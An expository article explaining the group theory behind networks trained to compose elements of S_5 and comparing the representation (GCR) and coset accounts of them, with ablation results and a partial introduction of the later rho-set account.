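# Representation and coset accounts of neural networks trained on finite group composition

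## The task, the networks and the group theory they require

Group composition is a toy problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained neural network's weights what algorithm the network computes. The network receives two elements of a finite group (two ways of shuffling five cards, say) and must output their product. Three teams studied this task on networks of the same design and published different accounts. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks store group elements as matrices, multiply the matrices and score each possible answer with a trace. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the set-up and concluded instead that individual neurons test whether the product lies in certain subsets of the group, called cosets, and that the network uses those memberships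 to find the answer. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then argued that both earlier teams had found true properties of single neurons, which arise from the same underlying structure, but that neither had explained how the neurons combine.

### The task and the network

A group is a set with an associative rule for multiplying any two of its elements. The set contains an identity e that leaves every element unchanged, and every element x has an inverse x⁻¹ with xx⁻¹ = x⁻¹x = e. The main test case is S_5, the group of the 120 permutations of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues chose it partly because of Cayley's theorem, by which every finite group is isomorphic to a subgroup of some permutation group. They infer that understanding composition of permutations means, in theory, understanding it for any group. This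 holds mathematically, but a network trained on another group might still compute its products differently.

The input is an ordered pair (x, y), and the correct output is xy. S_5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 such pairs, few enough to test a network on all of them. A candidate answer z can be compared with the correct one using the element g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity e exactly when z = xy. For a fixed input pair, g takes each value in the group once as z ranges over the group, so a perfect network's score peaks at g = e for every input pair.

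Each input is a list of 120 numbers, all zero except for a one at the position of that element. One matrix, the left embedding, turns x into 256 numbers, and a separate right embedding does the same for y. Separate embeddings suit a group in which xy and yx usually differ. A linear layer combines the 512 numbers into 128 sums, one for each hidden neuron. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. An unembedding matrix turns the 128 neuron outputs into 120 scores, or logits, one for each z, and the network's answer is the z with the highest logit.

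Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the linear layer, so one can multiply those matrices together and forget the 256-dimensional stage. Wu and colleagues write what remains in one line, with k running over the neurons:

f(z | x, y) = w_b(z) + Σ_k w_u^k(z) · ReLU( w_l^k(x) + w_r^k(y) )

The bias w_b(z) is a constant for each candidate answer z. The sum inside the ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation. Each neuron consists of three functions on the group: w_l takes the left input, w_r takes the right input, and w_u sets how much the neuron's output contributes to each candidate. Each function is a list of 120 numbers, so the whole network has 46,200 parameters (128 neurons times 360, plus 120 biases).

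The ReLU is the only place where x and y interact, and without it the network could not answer every input correctly. The logit would be a function of x and z plus a function of y and z. For any element c other than e, the logits of the correct answers xy, summed over all 14,400 input pairs, would then equal the summed logits of the wrong answers cxy, because each sum includes every combination of x and z once and every combination of y and z once. The correct logit therefore could not be the larger of the two on every input. Any account of these networks has to explain what the sum of ReLUs achieves, and the published accounts differ on this.

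Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. used the same training recipe for S_5. They drew 40% of the pairs (5,760) for training and ran 250,000 steps, each on the full training set, with a strong penalty on large weights. Chughtai et al. repeated the run from 50 random starting points and Stander et al. from 128. Wu et al. later trained 100 networks. The networks first memorize the training pairs and much later, quite suddenly, get the unseen pairs right, a pattern called grokking. In Chughtai et al.'s main run, memorization took about 2,000 steps, and the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply only between roughly steps 87,000 and 120,000.

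### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

A permutation x sends each object i in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to an object x(i). The product xy means "apply y, then x", so (xy)(i) = x(y(i)). Order matters. Let a swap 1 and 2, and let b swap 2 and 3. Then ab sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, while ba sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. (Stander and colleagues let products act on positions instead, which exchanges left and right in their lists of cosets.)

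A transposition swaps two objects, and every permutation is a product of transpositions. The number of transpositions in the product can vary (the identity is a product of none, or of the same swap done twice), but whether it is even or odd depends only on the permutation. S_5 has sixty even and sixty odd elements. Parities combine as they do when adding whole numbers, so the product of two odd permutations is even, and the product of an odd and an even permutation is odd.

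A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group. The even permutations form one, the alternating group A_5. For each object i, the 24 permutations that leave i in place form another, H_i, which is a copy of S_4 acting on the other four objects. If the objects are numbered 0 to 4, the 20 maps i → ai + b modulo 5 with a ≠ 0 form the Frobenius group F_20, which also appears in the trained networks. S_5 has 156 subgroups.

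To get a coset, one multiplies every element of a subgroup H by one fixed element g, on the left (gH) or on the right (Hg). The cosets of H on one side all have the same size and never overlap, so they divide the group into equal blocks. For the subgroups H_i the blocks have a plain meaning:

- Every element of the left coset gH_j first leaves j in place and then applies g, so it sends j to g(j). The five left cosets of H_j sort the permutations by where j goes.
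- Every element of the right coset H_i g applies g and then leaves i in place, so it sends g⁻¹(i) to i. The five right cosets of H_i sort the permutations by which object lands on i.

The set of all permutations that send j to i is therefore both a left coset of H_j and a right coset of H_i. There are 25 such sets, each with 24 elements.

This double role comes from conjugacy. The conjugate of H by g is the subgroup gHg⁻¹, which has the same structure as H but may contain different elements. Every element of gH_i g⁻¹ fixes the object g(i), because g⁻¹ carries g(i) to i, the middle factor fixes i, and g carries i back to g(i). So gH_i g⁻¹ = H_{g(i)}, and the five subgroups H_1 to H_5 are all conjugate to one another. For any subgroup H, gH = (gHg⁻¹)g, so every left coset of H is also a right coset of one of its conjugates.

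A normal subgroup equals all its conjugates, so its left and right cosets coincide. The only normal subgroups of S_5 are {e}, A_5 and S_5 itself. The cosets of a normal subgroup that contain x and y determine the coset that contains xy. For example, the parities of x and y determine the parity of xy. The left cosets of H_5 lack this property. The left coset containing x is determined by x(5), and the product xy sends 5 to x(y(5)). Unless y fixes 5, this is the value of x at some other object, about which x(5) gives almost no information. A method that tracks only the left cosets of H_5 for both inputs therefore cannot in general find the left coset of the product. It has to use different information about x than about y.

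### Representations and the seven irreps of S_5

A representation ρ assigns an invertible d × d matrix to every group element so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). Multiplying group elements then corresponds to multiplying matrices, which is closer to what a neural network's layers do. The sign representation uses 1 × 1 matrices, sending even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1. S_5 also has a representation by 5 × 5 permutation matrices, where P(x) moves the basis vector e_j to e_{x(j)}. Applying P(y) and then P(x) takes e_j to e_{x(y(j))}, so P(x)P(y) = P(xy).

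Every 5 × 5 permutation matrix fixes the all-ones vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and maps the four-dimensional space of vectors whose entries sum to zero into itself. In a basis made up of the all-ones vector and four vectors from that space, each matrix splits into a 1 × 1 block that always equals 1 and a 4 × 4 block. The 4 × 4 blocks form the standard representation of S_5.

The 4 × 4 block does not split any further. Let v be a nonzero vector in a subspace of the four-dimensional space that is stable under all permutations. The entries of v sum to zero, so they cannot all be equal, and some entries i and j must differ. Swapping those two entries and subtracting the result from v gives a nonzero multiple of e_i − e_j, which also lies in the subspace. Permuting the objects then yields every difference e_k − e_l, and these differences span the four-dimensional space, so the subspace is the whole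 space. A representation with no smaller nonzero stable subspace is called irreducible, or an irrep, and every representation of a finite group decomposes into irreps.

Removing the all-ones component from each basis vector e_i gives five vectors, b_i = e_i − (1/5)(1, 1, 1, 1, 1). They have equal lengths and each pair has cosine −1/4, so they are the corners of a four-dimensional regular simplex, the analogue of a tetrahedron. The matrices of the standard irrep permute these vectors, with ρ(x)b_i = b_{x(i)}.

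The stabilizer of a vector v is the subgroup of elements whose matrices leave v unchanged. The map g → ρ(g)v is constant on each left coset of the stabilizer and takes different values on different cosets, because ρ(g)v = ρ(h)v exactly when h⁻¹g lies in the stabilizer. The stabilizer of b_5 is H_5, so the map takes five values. The stabilizer of b_1 + b_2 consists of the 12 permutations that map the set {1, 2} to itself, so the map takes ten values. A vector with five different entries has the stabilizer {e}, so the map takes 120 values, one for each permutation.

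S_5 has seven irreps. Stander and colleagues label them by the seven ways of writing 5 as a sum of positive whole numbers, and the table gives these labels next to the more descriptive names.

| Irrep | Dimension | Label | One way to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | (5) | 1 for every permutation |
| sign | 1 | (1,1,1,1,1) | 1 for even, −1 for odd |
| standard | 4 | (4,1) | permutation matrices without the all-ones direction |
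| sign-standard | 4 | (2,1,1,1) | standard matrix times the sign |
| first 5-dimensional | 5 | (2,2,1) | S_5 permuting the six left cosets of F_20, without the all-ones direction |
| second 5-dimensional | 5 | (3,2) | the (2,2,1) matrix times the sign |
| 6-dimensional | 6 | (3,1,1) | standard matrices acting on antisymmetric 4 × 4 matrices A by A → ρAρᵀ |

By a general theorem, the squares of the dimensions add up to the size of the group, which here is 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120. All seven representations consist of real matrices, and in a suitable basis each matrix is orthogonal, so its inverse is its transpose.

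An irrep is faithful if it gives different matrices to different elements. The trivial and sign irreps are not faithful, and the sign alone can only narrow the product down to sixty candidates. The other five irreps are faithful. The elements that an irrep sends to the identity matrix always form a normal subgroup, and the only normal subgroups of S_5 are {e}, A_5 and S_5 itself. If an irrep sent all of A_5 to the identity matrix, it would have at most two different matrices. These would commute, so the irrep would have to be one-dimensional, but the other five all have higher dimension.

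### Characters

The character of a representation ρ is the function χ(g) = tr ρ(g), the trace of the matrix for g. Because tr(AB) = tr(BA), χ takes the same value on g and on any conjugate hgh⁻¹.

For the standard irrep the character is easy to compute by hand. The i-th diagonal entry of the permutation matrix P(g) is 1 if g leaves i in place and 0 otherwise, so the trace of P(g) counts the fixed points of g. The permutation matrix consists of the 1 × 1 block, which always contributes 1, and the standard block. Hence

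χ_std(g) = (number of fixed points of g) − 1.

| Type of permutation | How many | Sign | Fixed points | χ_std |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 1 | + | 5 | 4 |
| one swap | 10 | − | 3 | 2 |
| 3-cycle | 20 | + | 2 | 1 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | + | 1 | 0 |
| 4-cycle | 30 | − | 1 | 0 |
| 5-cycle | 24 | + | 0 | −1 |
| 3-cycle and a separate swap | 20 | − | 0 | −1 |

The rows are the conjugacy classes of S_5, the sets of mutually conjugate elements. A finite group has as many complex irreps as conjugacy classes, and S_5 has seven of each. A permutation that fixes four of the five objects must also fix the fifth, so the identity's character of 4 is two more than the next highest value.

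The trace of ρ(g) is largest at the identity for every faithful irrep, not only the standard one. Repeating any element g of a finite group often enough gives e, so the eigenvalues of ρ(g) are roots of unity, and none has a real part above 1. The trace of a d × d matrix ρ(g) is therefore at most d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1, which makes ρ(g) the identity matrix. For a faithful irrep, this happens only at g = e.

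The element g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ fixes the object y(j) exactly when z(j) = x(y(j)). By the fixed-point formula, χ_std(g) is therefore the number of objects on which z agrees with the true product xy, minus one. Chughtai and colleagues write their characters with xyz⁻¹ instead of x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The values are the same, because xyz⁻¹ is conjugate to the inverse of x⁻¹zy⁻¹, and a real character has equal values on an element and its inverse.

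### The Fourier transform on a group

The discrete Fourier transform splits a function on the numbers 0 to n − 1 into waves of different frequencies. Those numbers form a group under addition modulo n, and the frequencies correspond to its irreps. The same construction works for any finite group, with irreps in place of frequencies.

A function on S_5, such as a neuron's w_l, is a list of 120 numbers and so a point in 120-dimensional space. An irrep of dimension d supplies d² particular functions of this kind, one for each entry of its matrix: the entry in row r and column s of ρ(g), as g varies. The combinations of these functions form a subspace of dimension d². By Schur's orthogonality relations, the subspaces of different irreps are perpendicular to each other, and since the squares of the dimensions add up to 120, the seven subspaces fill the whole space. Every function on S_5 therefore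 splits, in exactly one way, into seven parts, one for each irrep. In formulas, the transform of f at ρ is a d × d matrix, and a second sum recovers f from the seven matrices:

f̂(ρ) = Σ_g f(g) ρ(g)

f(g) = (1/120) Σ_ρ d_ρ tr( f̂(ρ) ρ(g⁻¹) )

Each term of the second sum is the part of f that belongs to one irrep.

Researchers use the split by projecting a neuron's weights onto each subspace and measuring the share of the variance that falls there. Chughtai and colleagues note that for random weights the expected share is d²/120 for an irrep of dimension d, which is about 13% for the standard irrep and under 1% for the sign irrep. Roughly, Wu and colleagues assign a neuron to an irrep when more than 90% of the variance of each of its three functions lies in that irrep's subspace.

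The function that equals 1 on the permutations sending j to i, and 0 elsewhere, makes a good worked example. It is the entry in row i and column j of the permutation matrix, and in terms of the vectors b_i it equals

1/5 + b_iᵀ ρ_std(g) b_j.

The constant 1/5 is the trivial part, the second term is the standard part, and the other five parts are zero. The function depends only on whether an element is in one particular coset, and its Fourier transform is nonzero at only one nontrivial irrep.

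Stander and colleagues list 17 conjugacy classes of subgroups between {e} and S_5. The subgroup's indicator function, minus its constant part, lies within one irrep for only three of them: the classes of H_i, F_20 and A_5. For the two-element subgroup containing e and the swap of 1 and 2, they calculate that this function spreads over five irreps, with 20.3% of it in the standard irrep and 30.5% in the 6-dimensional one.

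## The representation account: multiply matrices, then take a trace

Chughtai and colleagues explained their networks with an algorithm they called group composition via representations, or GCR. It relies on the defining equation of a representation, ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). They credit the core idea to Sam Marks and the complete version to Nanda, who also showed that a single faithful irrep is enough.

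### The algorithm and why it gives the right answer

Fix an irrep ρ of dimension d. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the d × d matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. Give each candidate z the score tr(ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)) = tr ρ(xyz⁻¹), and answer with the highest-scoring z.

Each step fits a particular part of the network. An embedding matrix applied to a one-hot input is a lookup table, so the embeddings can store the d² entries of ρ(x) and of ρ(y). Because tr(AB) = Σ_ij A_ij B_ji, the score for a fixed z is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(xy), with the entries of ρ(z⁻¹) as weights, and the unembedding matrix can store those weights. Only step 2 multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another, so it has to happen in the hidden layer, where the ReLUs are.

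Let h = xyz⁻¹. By the earlier bound on characters, the trace of ρ(h) cannot exceed d, because its eigenvalues are roots of unity. When z = xy, h is e, so ρ(h) is the identity matrix and its trace is exactly d. The correct answer therefore attains the maximum for every group and irrep.

Another candidate ties with the correct answer only if its ρ(h) is also the identity matrix. Let K be the set of group elements that ρ sends to the identity matrix. The candidates with the top score are exactly the products kxy with k in K, so |K| candidates have it. For a faithful irrep, K contains only e, so only the correct answer gets the top score. For the sign irrep of S_5, K is A_5.

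A network can also add up scores from several irreps. If the weights are positive, every term is largest at z = xy, so the sum is too, and a wrong answer can tie only if it ties under every irrep in the sum. Irreps that are not faithful can therefore single out the correct answer in combination. In addition modulo 6, for example, one irrep gives the top score to errors of 0 and 3, and another gives it to errors of 0, 2 and 4, so only an error of 0 gets the top score from both. Chughtai and colleagues accordingly treat GCR as a family of independent circuits, one for each irrep, and a network may use any combination of them.

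### Modular addition as the cyclic case

GCR generalizes an algorithm that researchers had already found in a trained network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. (A transformer places an attention layer, which moves information between input positions, before a hidden layer like the one described above.) The weights showed that the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency ω = 2πk/113 with k a whole number, the embedding stores cos(ωx), sin(ωx), cos(ωy) and sin(ωy). The later layers combine these with the addition formulas

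cos(ω(x + y)) = cos(ωx)cos(ωy) − sin(ωx)sin(ωy)

sin(ω(x + y)) = sin(ωx)cos(ωy) + cos(ωx)sin(ωy)

and then score each z by cos(ω(x + y − z)), summed over several frequencies.

The numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 form a cyclic group, and its nontrivial real irreps are rotations of the plane:

R(x) = [ cos(ωx), −sin(ωx) ; sin(ωx), cos(ωx) ]

Rotating by ωy and then by ωx is the same as rotating by ω(x + y), so R(x)R(y) = R(x + y). The entries of this matrix equation give the addition formulas for cosine and sine. The trace of R(x + y − z) is 2cos(ω(x + y − z)), which is twice the score that Nanda and colleagues found. The sines and cosines in the embedding are the entries of R(x) and R(y), and choosing a frequency means choosing an irrep.

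The cyclic case also shows why a network might use more irreps than the proof requires. Because 113 is prime, each of these rotation irreps is faithful and could in theory solve the task alone, but only by a tiny margin. For any k, some wrong answer lies only 1/113 of a full turn from the right one and scores 2cos(2π/113) ≈ 1.997, while the right answer scores 2. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency generally scores much lower at another. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance of the logits. When they replaced the logits with that sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

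### A worked example in S_5

The margins in S_5 are much wider. In the earlier example, x swaps objects 1 and 2 and y swaps 2 and 3, so xy is the 3-cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. The standard score of z is the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place, minus one. The sign score is +1 if z and xy have the same parity and −1 otherwise.

| Candidate z | Objects on which z agrees with xy | Standard score | Sign score |
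|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| x | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| yx | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| identity | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| swap of 4 and 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

For every input pair, the correct answer scores 4 under the standard irrep. The ten candidates that differ from it by one swap score 2, and the next twenty score 1, so the correct answer leads by 2. Under the sign irrep, the correct answer ties with 59 other candidates, including the product taken in the wrong order.

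The sign irrep still helps when added to the standard one. All ten runners-up have the wrong parity, so adding the sign score with weight t lowers each of them by t and raises the correct answer by t. The margin over them grows to 2 + 2t. The twenty candidates that score 1 have the right parity, so they stay 3 behind. With t of at least one half, the overall margin rises from 2 to 3. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, and once the network is accurate, this loss shrinks roughly exponentially as the margin grows.

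### The evidence from the main S_5 network

Chughtai and colleagues examined one network trained on S_5 in detail, using four lines of evidence that mostly mirror those of Nanda and colleagues.

If the network uses GCR, its logits should be a weighted sum of characters, and one can check this from its outputs alone. The logits for all input pairs and all candidates form a list of 120³ = 1,728,000 numbers, and so do the values of χ(xyz⁻¹) for a given irrep. Chughtai and colleagues subtracted each input's average logit, then took the cosine between the two lists, which they called the logit similarity. It was 0.767 for the standard character, 0.509 for the sign character and zero for the other four nontrivial ones. The lists for different characters are perpendicular, so the squared cosines add up, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance. Replacing the logits with this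 two-character fit reduced the test loss by 70%, so the part that the characters do not explain was slightly harmful to the network's answers.

The two similarities also determine the proportions of the mixture. Because the two lists have equal length, the sign character's weight is 0.509/0.767 ≈ 0.66 times the standard character's, which is above the 0.5 at which the margin reaches 3.

**The embeddings and unembedding.** Chughtai and colleagues projected the neurons' functions of x and of y onto the seven irrep subspaces. For both inputs, 93.0% of the variance lay in the standard subspace and 6.95% in the sign subspace, with a residual of 0.00%. These subspaces have 16 and 1 dimensions, so the embeddings occupy 17 of 120 dimensions. Random weights would put about 14% of their variance there. The unembedding was slightly less concentrated in these subspaces, with 84.5% in the standard subspace,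 9.58% in the sign subspace and a residual of 5.96%. The same two irreps appear in all three matrices, as expected if the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y) in the embeddings and ρ(z⁻¹) in the unembedding.

**The neurons.** The 128 hidden neurons fell into separate groups. Seven carried only the sign irrep, 119 only the standard irrep, and two never switched on. This grouping was the same before and after the ReLU. Chughtai and colleagues then asked how much of each neuron's output, taken over all 14,400 input pairs, consists of entries of ρ(x), of ρ(y) and of ρ(xy):

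| Neurons | ρ(x) | ρ(y) | ρ(xy) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (7) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.00% |
| Standard (119) | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The equal thirds for the sign neurons follow from a short calculation. Write s_x and s_y for the signs of the inputs. A sign neuron of the form ReLU(s_x + s_y) outputs 2 when both signs are +1 and 0 otherwise, which is the same as

ReLU(s_x + s_y) = ½(1 + s_x + s_y + s_x s_y).

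Apart from the constant, this has equal parts of the sign of x, the sign of y and the sign of xy.

The ReLU makes a low share for ρ(xy) unavoidable in the standard neurons, where it is 11.3%, even though the layer is supposed to compute ρ(xy). For any pre-activation u, ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2. The u/2 term is a function of x plus a function of y, so it cannot contain any ρ(xy) signal, and all of that signal has to come from |u|/2.

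GCR depends on whether the later weights read only that small part. Chughtai and colleagues removed the ρ(x) and ρ(y) directions from the hidden activations and found no change in the loss. When they removed the standard ρ(xy) directions instead, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Guessing evenly among the 120 candidates would give a loss of ln 120 ≈ 4.79, so the damaged network strongly favored wrong answers.

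They could also recover the matrices ρ(xy) by projecting the hidden activations onto the ρ(xy) directions and then applying a linear change of basis. The resulting matrices matched the sign irrep completely and the standard irrep with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. Because the projection keeps only combinations of entries of ρ(xy), the small error alone is little evidence of how exact the network's arithmetic is. It does show that all sixteen entries of the standard matrix are present and separable. The same procedure recovered nothing for irreps that the network had not learned.

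The step from neurons to logits fits step 3 of GCR. The weights from the sign neurons lie 99.9% in the sign subspace, and those from the standard neurons lie 93.4% in the standard subspace. In a basis of matrix entries, the standard map is sparse, and its nonzero entries share one value and pair each entry of ρ(xy) with the matching entry of ρ(z⁻¹). This is the formula for the trace of a product of two 4 × 4 matrices.

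An ablation deletes or replaces part of a network's computation to measure the effect on performance. Chughtai and colleagues deleted the parts that GCR uses, expecting the loss to rise, and deleted everything else, expecting the loss to stay the same or fall.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| remove the standard ρ(xy) from the hidden activations | 7.55 |
| remove the sign ρ(xy) from the hidden activations | 0.0009 |
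| replace the neurons by exact entries of ρ(xy) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the 17 GCR directions of the unembedding | 12% below the unchanged network |
| keep only the unembedding's 5.96% residual | 4.80 |
| remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |

The sign rows fit the worked example. Without the sign part, the network still has a faithful irrep and its loss remains small, but the loss is a few hundred times larger because the margin is narrower. The row that replaces the real neurons with exact matrix entries is the strongest evidence for GCR, since the network does better when given the exact quantity it is supposed to compute under GCR.

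The same split between GCR and everything else can be used to track training. Restricted loss is computed with only the ρ(xy) directions of the hidden layer, a 17-dimensional subspace of 128 dimensions. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with only those directions removed, so it measures how well the network does by memory alone. Between memorization and the sudden drop in test loss, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was relying less on memorized pairs and more on the ρ(xy) directions long before its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

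Together, these measurements are strong evidence that the whole network is organized around the standard and sign irreps, and that the part of the hidden layer matching ρ(xy) produces the answers. Stander and colleagues later disputed whether the measurements also show that the network computes ρ(xy) by multiplying ρ(x) and ρ(y).

### Weak and strong universality

The title of the 2023 paper refers to the universality hypothesis in interpretability research, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same internal features and circuits. If it is true, findings about one small network should carry over to others. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways end up with the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they all follow the same principles but differ, somewhat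 arbitrarily, in how they carry them out. Here a feature is an irrep and a circuit is the GCR computation for that irrep.

An irrep counted as learned by one of the 50 networks trained on S_5 if its logit similarity exceeded 0.005. The sign and standard irreps appeared most often. The sign-standard irrep and the two 5-dimensional irreps appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the 6-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks learned two irreps, typically sign and standard, but some learned more.

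Four S_5 networks that they tabulated individually show how much the details vary:

| Seed | Irreps, in the order learned | Logit variance explained | Test loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, sign-standard, standard, one 5-dimensional | 39.05% | 3.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | sign, standard | 84.81% | 2.94 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | sign, standard, the other 5-dimensional | 59.89% | 4.32 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.17 × 10⁻⁸ |
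| 4 | sign, standard | 59.25% | 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁹ |

Characters account for 84.8% of the logit variance in the main network, but between 39% and 60% in the other three. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the rest to unwanted terms that ReLUs produce when they multiply, which the unembedding cannot fully filter out. The last column gives this explanation some support, because keeping only the ρ(xy) directions lowered the loss in all four networks. Still, an account that leaves 61% of the variance in a network's output unexplained is an incomplete description of that output, even if the unexplained part does not help the network choose its answer.

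They had expected networks to prefer simple irreps, with the number of independent matrix entries, d², as the measure of complexity. The two 4-dimensional irreps are the smallest faithful ones in S_5. On this measure a network should learn nothing larger and choose between those two at random. Neither expectation held. Networks often learned 5-dimensional irreps as well, and they chose the standard irrep more often than the sign-standard one, although the sign-standard irrep performs better for the same total size of weights. The characters show why it performs better. Multiplying the standard character by the sign turns the runners-up's score of 2 into −2, after which no wrong answer scores above 1. The correct answer wins by 3 with no help from a separate sign circuit. (Wu and colleagues later offered a reason for the uneven choice of irreps that depends on the vectors each irrep permutes.)

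The networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, but they did not learn the larger irreps in strict order of dimension. In the main network, the sign irrep appeared at about step 250 and the standard irrep at about step 50,000. Chughtai and colleagues also varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons. By their measures, every network that generalized used GCR. Even networks that never generalized learned the sign irrep early. Some small networks dropped the sign irrep late in training, which freed capacity for a larger one.

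From this, and from similar measurements on six other groups and on transformers, they concluded that weak universality holds for group composition and strong universality does not. Their main S_5 network contained two of the six possible circuits, and they learned which others can occur only by studying the larger collection of networks, so finding the possible circuits may require studying more than one network. They suggest that researchers could still compile something like a periodic table of the possible circuits for a task, even if nobody can predict which ones a given network will contain.

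The claim for weak universality covers only the training conditions tested. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows why this limit matters, noting that other training settings had led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition alone. The paper describes GCR as the generalization of the Fourier algorithm from angles to linear operators.

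### How a layer of ReLUs could multiply matrices

GCR specifies what each layer contains, and the evidence for its first and last steps comes directly from the weights. Step 2 is harder because it requires multiplying numbers that depend on x by numbers that depend on y, and a neuron can only sum its inputs and apply a ReLU.

For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues found the mechanism in full. Since s_x and s_y are each +1 or −1, their product comes out exactly from four neurons:

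2 s_x s_y = ReLU(s_x + s_y) + ReLU(−s_x − s_y) − ReLU(s_x − s_y) − ReLU(s_y − s_x)

If the signs agree, the first two terms contribute 2 and the others 0. If they differ, the last two terms contribute −2. (The appendix prints all four terms with plus signs, which would give 2 for every input, but the unembedding weights it reports have opposite signs for the two pairs, as the formula requires.) The main network's seven sign neurons appear to form two copies of this circuit that share one neuron. Wu and colleagues later described a two-neuron version, which computes s_x s_y as 1 − |s_x − s_y|, taking the 1 from the network's output bias.

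This works because the sign takes only two values, and Chughtai and colleagues point out that it amounts to an exclusive-or gate and not to general multiplication. For larger irreps they offer a similar formula. In a suitable basis most entries of their matrices are −1, 0 or 1, and for two such numbers p and q

pq = ReLU(p + q − 1) + ReLU(−p − q − 1) − ReLU(p − q − 1) − ReLU(−p + q − 1).

The formula is correct, but there are two problems with reading it as a description of the trained network. The first is the constant −1 inside each ReLU. The network's linear layer has no bias term to provide it. The embeddings could provide it, because they can hold any function of x, but the measured embeddings lie within the sign and standard subspaces, which contain no constant functions.

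The other obstacle is the number of neurons. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 scalar products. At four ReLUs each, that requires 256 neurons, but the main network has 119 standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues expect that networks use a more efficient method and mention Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices with fewer scalar products. Applied twice, it reduces the 64 products to 49, which would still take 196 neurons. A network could use fewer, since it only has to handle the 120 matrices of one irrep, and only well enough for the right candidate to score highest. But then it need not be multiplying entries at all.

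They did not work out which standard neurons form which products, and they say the matrix multiplication is challenging to interpret in general. They suspect that the 12.1% residual in the standard neurons is a by-product of multiplying with a single layer of ReLUs. Knowing that the neurons' functions w_l, w_r and w_u are combinations of entries of ρ does not explain why the logits peak at z = xy, because most such combinations would not produce that peak.

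*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) later gave one kind of answer for networks that use every irrep. In its account, each neuron's contribution depends on the inputs through a single representation, and all the nontrivial representations contribute equally. The logits then add up to approximately 2 at z = xy, 1 at z = x² and 1 at z = y², plus a constant, a pattern that resembles the expansion (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q². The x² and y² terms are unnecessary, but the correct answer still has the largest logit because the xy term counts double. The main S_5 network used only two of its six nontrivial irreps, so this sum over all of them does not explain how its 119 standard neurons work.

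## The ρ-set account: one circuit with both properties

The representation account doesn't explain which combinations of an irrep's matrix entries the neurons use, or why their summed outputs favor the correct answer. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, the first version of their paper, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks of the same design and found that each neuron's weights come from two vectors in a small set, which the irrep's matrices permute. The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, and the sum over all pairs depends on x, y and z only through g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Wu and colleagues claim this for only about half of the 100 S_5 networks they trained. Where it holds, it explains both the irreps that Chughtai and colleagues reported and the finding by Stander and colleagues that most neurons have weights almost exactly constant on the cosets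 of some subgroup.

### Vectors that an irrep permutes

A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that is permuted by every matrix ρ(g) of an irrep ρ. For example, the five simplex vectors b_1 to b_5, which are evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, form a ρ-set for the standard irrep of S_5 because ρ(g)b_i = b_{g(i)}.

Every vector v belongs to a ρ-set, namely the set of all vectors ρ(g)v. This set has one member for each left coset of the stabilizer of v, so vectors with larger stabilizers have smaller ρ-sets. One irrep can have several ρ-sets. In the standard irrep, for example, b_1 + b_2 generates a ρ-set of ten vectors.

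### The weights of each neuron

Wu and colleagues started from the fact that each neuron uses a single irrep. If a neuron uses an irrep of dimension d, then three d × d matrices of coefficients describe its three functions:

w_l(x) ≈ tr(ρ(x)A), w_r(y) ≈ tr(ρ(y)B), w_u(z) ≈ tr(ρ(z)C)

For the standard irrep, this replaces the neuron's 360 weights with 48 coefficients. They fitted the coefficients by least squares and looked for patterns in them. Each of the three matrices had approximately rank one, meaning it was close to a column vector times a row vector. If A = abᵀ, then tr(ρ(x)A) = bᵀρ(x)a, so two vectors specify the function. C was close to a positive multiple of BA, a relation they had guessed from earlier work on modular addition.

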